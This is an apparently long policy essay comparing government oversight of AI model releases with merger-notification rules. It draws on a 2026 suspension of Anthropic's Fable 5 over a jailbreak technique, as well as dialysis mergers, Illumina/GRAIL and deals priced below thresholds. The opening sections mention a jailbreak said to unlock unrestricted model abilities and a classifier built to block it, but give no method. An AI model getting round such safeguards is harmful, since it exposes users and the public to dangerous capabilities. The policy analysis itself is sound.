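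If that is right, suspending Fable 5 took little away from attackers, who could have used another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and the government has not published a technical case against it. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, summarises public reports of a more alarming claim, that the method gave access to the model's unrestricted abilities, including finding previously unknown flaws. Officials who believed this claim on June 12 had good reason to act before checking every detail.

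### Whether using a chatbot is an export

The directive was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of computer chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular Chinese customers. A licence requirement covering every foreign national had no precedent, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

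Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Commerce relied on its power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and on its power to require a licence where a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that neither is likely to cover the case. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But the rules require a "release", and someone who uses Fable 5 receives answers over the internet without seeing the model's files. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service that the export rules don't cover.

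Commerce could reply that a model's answers can reveal its technology, because a rival can use them for distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a release. Copying a model through its answers is harder and less certain, so it would be odd if that possibility made each conversation an export.

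Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had issued three advisory opinions saying that remote access to software is not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under the law. That bill would be unnecessary if Commerce already had the power to regulate remote access. The firm thinks the concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given the models' reported abilities, but it objects to the leap from that concern to a ban on users in every country.

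Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew the directive a week later, so the courts may never rule on its legality. The next developer to receive such a directive will have to decide whether to obey without knowing whether it is lawful.

### The terms of return

On June 26, Commerce let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

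In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests to the main model and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong.

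The company also made four broader commitments. It promised to give the government more early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to assign staff to help test them. It would quickly report serious jailbreaks to officials and share its fixes. It would also provide people and computing power for joint research, and support a common industry standard.

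In merger terms, this was a behavioural remedy. The new classifier dealt with the immediate concern, and the commitments changed how Anthropic would handle future models. A merger remedy normally comes with a public document that sets out what the company must do and what happens if it doesn't. Here the public has a blog post by Anthropic and a message on X from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Another developer couldn't tell from these statements how strong its own safeguards would have to be.

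### OpenAI waits

While Fable 5 was still offline and OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to limit the new model at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch.

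OpenAI agreed and described the arrangement as voluntary. But sources told Tom's Hardware that Lutnick had phoned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to warn against a public release without approval. The limited release of GPT-5.6 began on June 26, when the first partners got access. After more testing and meetings, the administration approved a general release, which came on July 9, 13 days after the limited one began.

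The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the day the limited release began, argues that the supposedly voluntary order had become an approval system in practice. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion. It argues that OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market and would have interpreted any request with that in mind.

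This seems right, at least for the summer of 2026. Two weeks after the Fable directive, a polite request from the White House was enough to delay a major product. The threat may not have been the only reason. OpenAI already had a working relationship with CAISI and considered GPT-5.6 comparable to Mythos 5 in capability, so it may have seen some value in a cautious start. Still, Altman told users that the limited launch was "bad news" and told staff that it was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement.

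### A call-in power without rules

The Fable 5 case resembles a merger regulator calling in a deal that the companies did not have to notify. The developer released a model lawfully, a third party raised a concern, the government halted the release while it investigated, and the two sides negotiated a remedy. But merger regulators' call-in powers come from competition law, whereas Commerce adapted a power meant for exports.

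The argument for working this way is that it is fast. The government stopped Fable 5 three days after launch and had a fix in place 18 days later. By comparison, after El Paso Natural Gas bought a rival, it kept it for 17 years. Unlike the companies in a midnight merger, a developer selling a leading model has to advertise it, so the government doesn't need a filing to learn that the model exists.

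The government also had far more leverage than it usually has over a completed merger, because Anthropic earned nothing from Fable 5 while it was offline and so had a strong incentive to settle quickly. The same letter would have had very little effect on an open model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

The speed also depended on luck, because the government acted on work that Amazon's researchers happened to do. Without their report, officials might have learned of the weakness from an attack. If the danger had come from a model that a developer was using only internally, no public launch would have alerted them. So the episode is good evidence that the US government can stop a released model, but much weaker evidence that it can find out which models to stop.

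The lack of a procedure also caused harm. A narrower order could have required Anthropic to block the technique, or to restrict security-related requests, while CAISI examined the report. Instead, the order limited access by nationality, which had little to do with the technical problem, and it cut off American users as well. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", so a large number of users lost access over a weakness that, on the company's evidence, gave attackers nothing new.

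Secrecy also made it hard to judge the government's motives. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed the military to use them for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it is fighting in court. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, was less sympathetic to Anthropic, which had spent months telling everyone how dangerous its model was. If Commerce had published its reasons and a standard that applied to every developer, outsiders could have checked whether it treated Anthropic differently.

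Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute that makes the process transparent and bases it on technical facts. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review, and the emergency orders in pending bills would partly provide this. On balance, the episode supports legislation of this kind. The government acted quickly because it could order a shutdown, and a statute could preserve that power while requiring officials to state their concern and choose a measure that fits it.

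A waiting period might not have prevented the dispute, however. The government had helped to test Fable 5 before launch and still ordered restrictions three days afterwards, because someone else had found something new. Giving outside researchers more time with the model before general release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, might reveal more such problems earlier. It won't reveal them all, since people will look for ways around a model's safeguards for as long as they can use it. An AI regulator would therefore probably have to reopen its decisions far more often than merger agencies do.

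## Dialysis clinics and the US threshold increase of 2001

Most mergers attract little public attention, unlike the launch of Fable 5. In 2001 a change in the law freed American companies from reporting well over a thousand mergers a year. Economists have used the change to measure what regulators miss when companies don't have to report a deal.

The original notification threshold of $15 million did not rise with inflation. A law signed in December 2000 raised it to $50 million, effective February 1, 2001, as the FTC explained when it revised its rules. Companies reported 4,926 deals in fiscal year 2000 and 1,187 in fiscal year 2002. The legal test for a harmful merger stayed the same, even for deals that companies no longer had to report.

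### More mergers between competitors

Part of the fall in filings came from a slump in mergers of every size, so a simple comparison of the years before and after 2001 would be misleading. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, dealt with this by comparing two groups. The new threshold exempted one group of mergers, while the other was large enough to need a filing throughout. Both groups went through the same slump. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) gives these yearly averages, and dividing investigations by mergers gives the last row:

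| Yearly average | Newly exempt, 1994–2000 | Newly exempt, 2002–2011 | Still reportable, 1994–2000 | Still reportable, 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 1,732 | 5 | 1,240 | 950 |
| Mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 | 1,536 | 1,271 |
| Investigations | 160 | 12 | 286 | 250 |
| Investigations per 100 mergers | 7.5 | 0.8 | 18.6 | 19.7 |

The chance of an investigation fell by about 90% for newly exempt mergers and rose slightly for the others. The figure of 12 investigations is rough, because Wollmann could see only the DOJ's investigations that began without a filing and doubled their number to allow for the FTC's. But the fall is so large that a moderate error in this figure would not change the conclusion.

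Companies also changed which mergers they attempted. Regulators mostly challenge mergers between competitors, so if fear of review had been deterring some of these, they should have become more common once companies no longer had to file. Wollmann counted two firms as competitors if they shared a four-digit industry code, then measured how much mergers between competitors grew relative to other mergers.

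Excluding deals above $150 million, mergers between competitors rose relative to other mergers by 293 a year among newly exempt deals and by 58 a year among deals that still needed a filing. Subtracting the 58 to account for increases unrelated to the threshold leaves about 235 extra mergers between competitors a year. Including the larger deals raises the estimate to 324. Over ten years, the threshold change concentrated more than $50 billion of US output, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019).

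These estimates use only deals with a published price, and about 60% of deals have none. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023), Wollmann examined 73,685 deals without a published price and found that mergers between competitors became more common relative to other mergers after 2001, as they did among deals with one. Deals with no published price also became nearly 50% more common relative to deals with one. Law firms warn clients that announcing an exempt merger can alert the authorities, so some companies probably kept quiet to avoid this.

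A lack of press coverage matters because the press was the agencies' main way of learning about mergers without filings. Senator Philip Hart, one of the politicians the HSR Act is named after, complained in 1975 that if the *Wall Street Journal* missed a merger, the FTC and the DOJ might well miss it too.

None of this proves that customers suffered. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers but objects to calling them harmful. Some companies may have merged because it had become cheaper and quicker, or because they no longer risked having a harmless deal challenged by mistake. Industry codes are also much too broad to show which companies compete. For example, two funeral homes a thousand miles apart share a code but have no customers in common. Stapp cites a review of 80 price-fixing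 indictments from the 1970s. In 52 of them, the industry covered by the code was at least 100 times the size of the affected market.

Wollmann, too, had conceded that the 2019 findings alone could not show which threshold was best. To answer the objection, a researcher needs an industry with clearly identifiable competitors and records of what happens to their customers.

### A monopoly for $4 million

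Dialysis machines filter the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Most American patients go to a clinic three times a week for about four hours each time, so they rarely travel more than 20 miles, and a clinic competes only with others nearby. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, sets most of the prices. Clinics therefore compete for patients by offering better care, and a clinic with no competitor has less reason to spend money on it.

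Wollmann (2020), in an early version of *How to Get Away with Merger*, valued a typical clinic at about $4 million. If the threshold is $75 million and a chain buys a smaller one with 18 clinics, the deal is worth $72 million and the companies don't have to notify the FTC. If the smaller chain has 20 clinics, the deal is worth $80 million and the companies must report all 20. The effect on patients in any one town is the same in both cases, which makes dialysis a good industry for isolating the effect of notification.

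Regulators measure the effect of a merger on competition with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. If two firms with shares of *a* and *b* per cent merge, the index rises by:

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

In a town with two clinics of equal size, a merger raises the index by 2 × 50 × 50 = 5,000 points, from 5,000 to the maximum of 10,000. If one clinic has 70% of the patients and the other 30%, the increase is 4,200. In a market with ten equal firms, a merger of two adds 2 × 10 × 10 = 200. Under the federal guidelines of 2010, regulators presumed that a merger was likely to increase market power if it added more than 200 points in a highly concentrated market.

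The two-clinic merger exceeds that level by a factor of 25, but the buyer pays about $4 million, or 3% of the 2026 threshold of $133.9 million. At that price, a chain could buy its only competitor in each of 33 towns for a total of $132 million, creating 33 monopolies without notifying either agency.

Such a monopoly can last because many states require anyone opening a new clinic to prove that the area needs it. When Kaiser applied in September 2009 to open a clinic on the Hawaiian island of Maui, the only provider there, Liberty Dialysis, fought the application until June 2013.

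### What happened to patients

Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* summarises the final version of the study, which covers about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017. Companies had to report only about half of them. The FTC prevented around 300, usually by letting a larger deal go ahead on condition that the companies sold the clinics in towns where they competed.

When companies had to report a purchase, the FTC rarely intervened if the buyer had no clinic nearby, but it intervened in almost 90% of the purchases that would have left a market highly concentrated. It hardly ever intervened in purchases that were exempt from reporting, even when they created a monopoly. Overall, exemption made enforcement about 90% less likely.

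Lack of notice is the most convincing explanation. The FTC might instead have cared more about big deals, but Wollmann tested this in the earlier version by looking only at purchases the agency had definitely heard about, and found that it was no more likely to intervene when the whole deal was larger.

Patients did worse after exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration, which the study defines as adding more than about 500 points to the index. After adjusting for how ill patients were, the share who survived the year fell by 2 percentage points, from 86%, and the share who went to hospital rose by 4 points, from 64%. Patients' health at these clinics had been stable before the sale, so the buyers don't seem to have chosen clinics that were already declining.

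Large chains may run clinics badly whether or not they have competitors nearby, but this doesn't seem to explain all of the decline in care after exempt purchases. Microeconomic Insights' *How acquisitions affect firm behavior and performance* reports that large chains replace skilled nurses with less skilled technicians and give each employee more patients. After a chain takes over, patients are 6.1% more likely to go to hospital in a given month. However, Wollmann's method accounts for each chain's usual quality of care, and the extra decline appeared only where an exempt purchase had removed a lot of competition. When companies had to report similar purchases, the FTC usually made them sell the clinics concerned, and patients' health didn't follow the same pattern.

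### $2.1 billion against $10 million

Wollmann then estimated what would have happened if companies had needed to report every dialysis merger. He applied the FTC's record on reported deals to the exempt ones, assumed that companies would not have proposed deals the FTC was likely to stop, and estimated how more competition would have changed care.

The earlier version shows the calculation for one year. By 2007, compulsory notification would have prevented about 259 clinic purchases in 159 local markets, which had just under 80,000 patients in total. The average survival rate would have been about 1.2 percentage points higher, adding roughly 920 years of life, which the study valued at $109 million.

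For the whole period, the final version puts the benefits at about $2.1 billion and the government's extra costs at $10 million. Both figures are sensitive to the assumptions. The earlier version also counted benefits for 7 to 15 years after 2017, and put the total at $3.6 billion to $4.7 billion, with costs of up to $49 million. Even if the benefits were only $2.1 billion and the costs were $49 million, the benefits would be more than 40 times the costs.

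Review is cheap partly because the FTC rejects few filings at the first stage and clears most quickly. The office that reads them cost between $3.5 million and $6 million a year during the study period, when the agency evaluated about 2,000 mergers a year. Deterrence also saves money because the FTC doesn't have to review mergers that companies decide not to propose. Still, Congress would have to pay for additional staff to read the new filings. Otherwise, the filings would go unread or take staff away from other cases.

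The $10 million leaves out what companies would spend preparing the filings, though including it probably wouldn't reverse the result. About 2,000 of the clinic purchases were exempt, so compliance would have to cost around $1 million per clinic to cancel out the benefits. Many of those clinics were sold in groups that would each need only one filing, so the cost per filing would have to be even higher. Wollmann suggests a simpler form for small deals to keep this burden low.

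Notification requirements can also prevent useful mergers, because some owners don't want to deal with a regulator. This loss is harder to measure, but it looks small in dialysis, since takeovers by chains tended to make care worse. It could matter much more in an industry where small firms often gain from joining a larger one.

### Hospitals give a different answer

The case for lower thresholds would be stronger if other industries showed the same harm, but *In the Shadow of Antitrust Enforcement* (Brand, Garmon and Rosenbaum, 2023) did not find it among hospitals. The paper studied 558 hospital mergers from 2009 to 2016, using confidential records of which ones the companies had reported. Prices rose by about 5% on average, and the paper found no evidence that they rose more after unreported mergers than after reported ones.

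The paper suggests that insurers or others may have told the agencies about worrying mergers whether or not the hospitals filed. An insurer that negotiates prices with two local hospitals has a strong reason to complain when they merge. Dialysis patients are less likely to have someone complain on their behalf, because Medicare sets most of the prices in advance and a fall in quality is harder to notice than a higher bill.

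Brand and colleagues looked only at mergers that went ahead, so their comparison would not show whether the duty to file had stopped hospitals from proposing the worst mergers. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Wollmann's estimate of deterrence, but it suggests that notification matters most where nobody else is likely to alert regulators.

*The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, a newer study of the 2001 change, also finds a shift towards mergers within the same industry, and large differences between manufacturing and services. A single lower threshold for the whole economy could therefore produce many useful filings in some industries and mostly paperwork in others. Chicago Booth, Wollmann's former business school, reports that Wollmann has suggested setting separate thresholds for different industries or leaving smaller mergers to the states. Several states, including California,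 New York and Illinois, have since set up their own health care notification programmes.

### Deals priced just under the threshold

The dialysis mergers were exempt because clinics are cheap, and Wollmann saw no sign that the chains had adjusted purchase prices to avoid filing. Other companies apparently do adjust prices for this reason. Three business professors, John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart, examined US mergers from 2001 to 2019 and found about 40% more deals than expected just below the threshold.

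A preference for round numbers can make deals cluster at certain prices. Wollmann's data contain 293 deals at exactly $50 million, and no more than ten in each of the nearby $100,000 price bands that the appendix lists. But *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), the professors' summary of their study, explains why round numbers can't account for their result. The cluster moved every year as the FTC adjusted the threshold. It did not appear among hotel and property deals, which never need a filing, or around the following year's threshold. A later Financial Forum analysis of newer deals confirms the pattern.

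The contracts suggest how companies keep deals below the threshold. Deals just below it are more likely to include an earnout, a later payment that depends on how well the business performs. Suppose a buyer pays $125 million in cash and promises up to $20 million more if sales grow. The deal's value then depends on an estimate of what that promise is worth today. If the buyer estimates $8 million, the deal is valued at $133 million, just below the 2026 threshold. If the estimate is $15 million, the companies may have to file.

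A seller may also accept a lower price if the buyer rewards the target's owners or managers in other ways. Buyers in these deals more often gave the target's chief executive a job, extended the directors' insurance, or agreed to bear more of the loss if the seller had broken the contract's terms.

The deals just below the threshold were more often between direct competitors, especially in the same state and in concentrated industries. When the companies announced them, the share prices of other firms in the industry tended to rise. Those share prices would tend to fall if investors expected a merger to create a more efficient competitor, because its rivals would lose business. In retail, prices of the affected products also rose afterwards.

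Aggarwal and Baxamusa's *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* provides good evidence that a ban on manipulating prices would not solve the problem. The paper covers targets listed on the stock market, where a seller can't easily accept an artificially low price because everyone can see what the shares are worth and the shareholders usually vote on the deal. As expected, these deals did not cluster below the threshold.

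Yet the exempt mergers seemed to reduce competition. Compared with mergers just above the threshold, they led to less spending on research, fewer patents and less investment in equipment. Competitors that had not merged also cut their research and investment, and their profits rose. Weaker competition explains this better than savings from ending duplicate research inside the merged companies, which would have done customers little harm.

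Aggarwal and Baxamusa also found that the cuts were larger when a company made an exempt purchase before its first reported one. They suspect that a company behaves more carefully once the agencies have looked at it. If so, a filing can affect later deals that are too small to need one.

### When a takeover isn't legally a merger

Companies can also avoid filing, whatever the price, by changing the form of a deal. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion to license technology from Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. Groq's founder and chief executive, its president and its core engineers went to work for Nvidia. This kind of deal is called an acquihire, because the buyer hires a company's key staff without acquiring the company.

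The payment was about 150 times the 2026 threshold, but the companies did not file. The law firm HSF Kramer explains that Groq remains free to license the same technology to others, and the FTC has long held that such a non-exclusive licence is not an asset under the filing rules. Hiring people doesn't require a filing either. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked Nvidia in a March 2026 letter whether it had chosen this structure to escape review. They argued that the technology would be worth much less to other companies now that the people developing it had left.

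Under US Rule 801.90, the agencies must disregard any device that companies use for the purpose of avoiding a filing, and look at the substance of the deal. The best-known recent case involved Toshiba, which needed to sell its medical equipment business before its financial year ended on March 31, 2016, too soon to get clearance. In March, Canon paid $6.1 billion for a single non-voting share and options to buy the rest, while a company created for the deal held the voting shares. Canon then filed, waited for clearance and used its options in December.

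The agencies argued that Canon had really owned the business since March, because it had paid the full price and would bear any loss. Canon and Toshiba settled in 2019 for $2.5 million each. In an earlier case, the British construction company Beazer paid $760,000 after buying shares in a target through a partnership that did not have to file.

HSF Kramer thinks the rule doesn't normally apply to acquihires. Canon's arrangement was temporary and ended with Canon owning the business, whereas Groq still exists, runs its own cloud service and has no agreement to become part of Nvidia later. HSF Kramer also believes that companies are allowed to deliberately price a deal just below the threshold, since the amount they pay really is too low to require a filing. Wollmann, however, describes manipulating a deal's value to avoid notification as forbidden.

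The disagreement depends partly on whether the price is genuine. If a seller simply accepts less money, it is hard to say what the agencies should disregard. If the buyer moves $10 million of the price into a generous employment contract, the agencies can argue that the substance of the deal exceeds the threshold. After the Canon case, FTC staff proposed a stricter test based on whether the benefit behind the structure comes from avoiding or delaying a filing. HSF Kramer considers this test too simple. Its clients would benefit from a narrow reading, but it is right that the agencies have enforced the rule only occasionally and in fairly blatant cases.

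*Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026) counts eight transactions between AI developers and large technology companies that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023. Nearly all fell outside merger law, usually because the investor had gained influence but not control. But Brazil used a discretionary power over deals below its thresholds to order a review of Microsoft's deal with the AI company Inflection. It reasoned that the arrangement was economically much like an ordinary acquisition.

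A broader definition would cover more of these deals, but also many ordinary investments and licences. Even so, a $20 billion deal in which a company's leaders leave seems to justify a filing. Congress or the FTC could require one whenever a company both licenses a competitor's main technology and hires most of its senior engineers, without having to prove why the companies structured the deal that way.

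### Would a short filing work for smaller AI systems?

Training compute can mislead a regulator, much as the price of a clinic does. A small agent that can change prescriptions in a hospital could injure patients, while a much larger model that only drafts advertisements probably won't. But larger models tend to be more capable, so compute is probably a better guide to whether a model could help with a cyberattack than price is to whether a merger will create a local monopoly.

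AI developers could also copy both kinds of avoidance. One could stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under the US threshold. Another could distil a large model into a small one that falls below it. A rule like 801.90 could require the regulator to count the compute used to train the larger model too. But it would be difficult to prove that the developer meant to avoid a filing, because there are good commercial reasons to make small models, such as lower running costs.

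An AI regulator might not notice models clustering just below its reporting threshold. Kepler and his colleagues could find deals clustered below the merger threshold because commercial databases record many mergers that companies never report to the government. A regulator that receives filings only for models above 10^26 operations has no comparable list of models just below that level.

A short filing for smaller systems would help with this. It could include the developer's name, the underlying model, an estimate of the training compute, the agent's tools and intended use, and any safety test results. If something went wrong, the regulator could quickly find other agents built on the same model. With a call-in power, the regulator could also ask for more information before an accident.

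But a short form would reveal less about an AI agent than about a merger. An official who has the addresses and patient numbers of two dialysis clinics can work out in minutes that merging them would create a monopoly. Officials have no formula for estimating an agent's potential harm from a description, so someone would have to test the agent. A developer that had run no tests could truthfully report that it had found no problems.

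Any company can take a model whose files are public, train it a little further and connect it to its own software. Requiring a filing for every such system would also give the regulator far more than it could read. Wollmann's idea of separate thresholds for different industries seems more practical. The duty to notify could apply to agents that act without a person's approval in a few areas where mistakes are serious, such as prescribing drugs or controlling electricity supplies, however much compute was used to train them.

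Even then, the dialysis results would not necessarily apply to AI. Much of the estimated benefit came from deterring companies from proposing mergers, because they knew the FTC would recognise a local monopoly and act. Developers will have little reason to hold back a dangerous agent if they expect the regulator to leave the form unread or to be unable to tell from it that the agent is dangerous.

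## Illumina and GRAIL: a competition concern in a company with almost no sales

The dialysis chains avoided review because each clinic they bought was cheap. Illumina paid about $8 billion for GRAIL, an American company developing a blood test for cancer, but the deal still fell below every notification threshold in the European Union, because those thresholds mostly depend on turnover and GRAIL had no European sales. The European Commission reviewed and prohibited the deal anyway. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had no power to review it.

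### A test that needed Illumina's machines

Illumina makes machines that read DNA. It created GRAIL and spun it out in 2016 to develop a single test for many cancers (Proffitt, 2023, *European Commission Levies Record Fines on Illumina, GRAIL Merger*). In September 2020, Illumina agreed to buy GRAIL back.

Illumina and GRAIL did not sell competing products, but other companies developing tests similar to GRAIL's relied on Illumina's machines and chemicals. The Commission worried that if Illumina owned GRAIL, it could charge those companies more, supply them late or refuse them technical help, and so harm innovation in "the emerging market for blood-based early cancer detection tests" (quoted in *EU fines Illumina €432M for completing Grail acquisition without approval*).

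Illumina also earned money from every test its customers ran, so harming them would have reduced its own sales. Suppose it makes $50 on each test a rival runs and $300 on each test GRAIL sells. Driving out a rival would then be profitable if more than one in six of the rival's customers switched to GRAIL. These figures are hypothetical, and the real ones were very uncertain in 2020 because the market barely existed. Illumina offered its customers long supply contracts to address the concern, and argued that owning GRAIL would get the test to patients sooner.

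Turnover couldn't reflect any of this. The main EU test requires the companies to have combined worldwide sales above €5 billion, and at least two of them to have EU sales above €250 million each. A second test has lower figures but also requires two companies with European sales. A buyer could therefore pay €100 billion for a company with no European customers without having to notify the Commission. Turnover gives a rough idea of how many customers a merger could affect when the business is established, but for a company like GRAIL it shows only that the product isn't on sale yet.

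### Six countries ask the Commission to step in

Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets countries ask the Commission to examine a merger that falls below the EU thresholds but threatens competition in their territory. The EU wrote it largely for countries that had no merger control of their own, which in 1989 included the Netherlands. For years the Commission discouraged other countries from referring deals that their own laws didn't cover. But according to the lawyers Caspary, Nigro and colleagues (2024), from March 2021 it claimed that it could review deals that met no threshold anywhere in the EU, even after they had closed.

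France referred the GRAIL deal, and Belgium, Greece, Iceland, the Netherlands and Norway joined the request. The Commission accepted the request on April 19, 2021, according to the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence (2024). Illumina objected that GRAIL had no business in the EU and that the deal met no national threshold, according to Legal Dive. But once the Commission had accepted the case, EU law barred the companies from closing the deal before it was cleared.

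American regulators had no such difficulty, since the US threshold depends mainly on a deal's price. The FTC sued to stop the acquisition in March 2021. In May it dropped its request for a preliminary injunction, because the EU review was already preventing the companies from closing the deal.

Illumina closed the deal in August 2021, a month after the Commission had opened an in-depth investigation. Chemistry World's *EU and US competition authorities object to firms completing merger without approval* quotes the competition lawyer Salomé Cisnal de Ugarte, who thought the companies had preferred "the risk of a gargantuan fine" to paying a break-up fee. The break-up fee was $300 million, and the maximum fine was a tenth of annual turnover, or roughly $320 million on Illumina's 2020 sales. Closing early risked a fine only slightly larger than the break-up fee, and if Illumina won in court,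 it would pay nothing and keep GRAIL.

The Commission prohibited the merger in September 2022. In July 2023 it fined Illumina €432 million, the maximum, because Illumina's sales had grown in the meantime. Davis Polk's *European Commission imposes highest ever gun-jumping fine* (2023) puts the previous record at €124.5 million. The Commission also fined GRAIL €1,000, the first time it had fined a target for gun-jumping. MedTech Dive reports that the Commission called the breach "unprecedented and very serious". It later ordered Illumina to sell GRAIL.

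### The Commission loses, but Illumina has already given up GRAIL

Agence Europe's *Illumina/Grail merger, EU General Court rules for first time on referral mechanism* reported that the EU's General Court had sided with the Commission in July 2022. The higher Court of Justice set that judgment aside on September 3, 2024, ruling that the Commission cannot accept a referral of a below-threshold deal from a national authority that has no power to review the deal under its own law. The Times of San Diego reported that the court described the thresholds as an important guarantee of foreseeability and legal certainty. The court said legislators would have to change the thresholds if they missed harmful mergers.

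The ruling removed the legal basis for the prohibition and the €432 million fine, which Illumina no longer had to pay. The court did not decide whether the merger would have harmed competition.

Illumina had already given up GRAIL by then. In 2023, the FTC had ordered it to sell the company. That December, an American appeals court told the FTC to reconsider how it had weighed Illumina's supply offer, but accepted most of the FTC's case. Within days, Illumina announced that it would divest GRAIL, which became a separate listed company in June 2024. Fierce Biotech's *EU high court hands Illumina consolation prize* reports that Illumina kept a 14.5% stake.

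The Commission's theory of harm was much the same as the FTC's, but the FTC had undisputed jurisdiction. The Commission spent over three years on a case it had no right to open. Its intervention may also have made things worse in 2021, because the FTC dropped its injunction request, relying on a European ban that Illumina then ignored.

### Buying a drug to stop it

Illumina wanted GRAIL's test to succeed. In other cases, a company buys a future competitor to shut down its product, which economists call a killer acquisition. The drug company Questcor sold Acthar, a treatment for a rare seizure disorder in infants, and raised its price from $40 a vial to more than $34,000. In 2013, Questcor bought the US rights to Synacthen, a potential rival. The FTC alleged it did this to protect its monopoly, and Questcor's owner paid $100 million to settle in 2017.

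Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma tried to measure how common this is in *Killer Acquisitions* (2021). They followed more than 16,000 drug projects and recorded whether development continued after a takeover. They counted a project as overlapping with the buyer's business if it treated the same kind of illness by the same biological mechanism as one of the buyer's drugs. Comparing overlapping projects with other acquired projects matters because takeovers disrupt research even when the buyer has no competing product.

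Buyers were 23.4% less likely to continue overlapping projects than other acquired projects. The gap was widest where the buyer faced little competition or its own patent had many years left, because a new rival would then reduce its profits most. Cunningham and her colleagues estimated from this that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions. These deals were unusually common just below the US notification threshold.

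A buyer might also drop an overlapping project to avoid paying for the same research twice. A buyer with that motive would likely move the target's scientists or technology to other projects, but the study found little sign of that.

The result may not apply outside the drug industry. *Mergers in the Digital Economy* (2021), by Axel Gautier and Joe Lamesch, examined 175 purchases by Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft and found only one possible killer acquisition. The buyers discontinued most of the products, but usually seemed to want the technology or the staff. But Gautier and Lamesch had to infer motives from public information, and it is harder to tell whether two apps would have competed than whether two drugs would have.

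Another objection is that blocking too many acquisitions would mean fewer new drugs get far enough to attract a buyer, because many founders and investors start companies in the hope of selling them. The estimate is also a reason to be selective, since at least 92 of every 100 acquisitions in the sample were not killer acquisitions. A regulator therefore needs to see these deals but should let nearly all of them through.

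### Counting the price as well as the sales

Germany and Austria changed their thresholds in 2017 so that a price above €400 million in Germany or €200 million in Austria could trigger a filing even if the target had very low sales. The reasoning is that a buyer paying €1 billion for a company with hardly any revenue must expect something valuable from it later.

The target must also have substantial activity in Germany. Otherwise a company would have to notify Germany whenever it paid a high price for a business anywhere in the world. Because sales can't be the measure, German guidance counts other activity, such as app users or a research laboratory.

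This makes the threshold less clear than it looks. In 2020, Meta agreed to buy Kustomer, a small maker of customer-service software, for about $1 billion. The price was far above the German threshold, but Meta disputed whether Kustomer was active enough in Germany to require a filing. The German authority decided in December 2021 that Meta had to file, and cleared the deal two months later. Meanwhile the Commission, reviewing the deal on a referral from Austria, was concerned enough about competition to make Meta promise to keep its messaging services open to Kustomer's competitors for ten years.

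The GRAIL deal might still not have required notification in Germany. Illumina was paying about 17 times the German threshold, but the target must also have substantial activity in Germany, and GRAIL, which had no European business, probably didn't. To require notification of such a deal, a country would have to drop the local-activity condition and accept filings for many foreign mergers that don't affect it.

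### Calling in the exceptions

A call-in power avoids this problem by letting the regulator choose which mergers to review. *Catch Me If You Can Part II*, a 2026 briefing by the law firm Weil, lists nine EU countries that have one: Cyprus, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden.

The criteria usually combine a low financial threshold with a judgement about competition. In Denmark, according to Chambers' *Small Fish, Tight Net*, the companies must have combined Danish sales of at least 50 million kroner (about €7 million), and the authority must see a risk that the merger will significantly impede competition. Italy requires a "concrete" risk, and either the deal must meet one of the country's two ordinary turnover tests or the companies must have worldwide sales above €5 billion.

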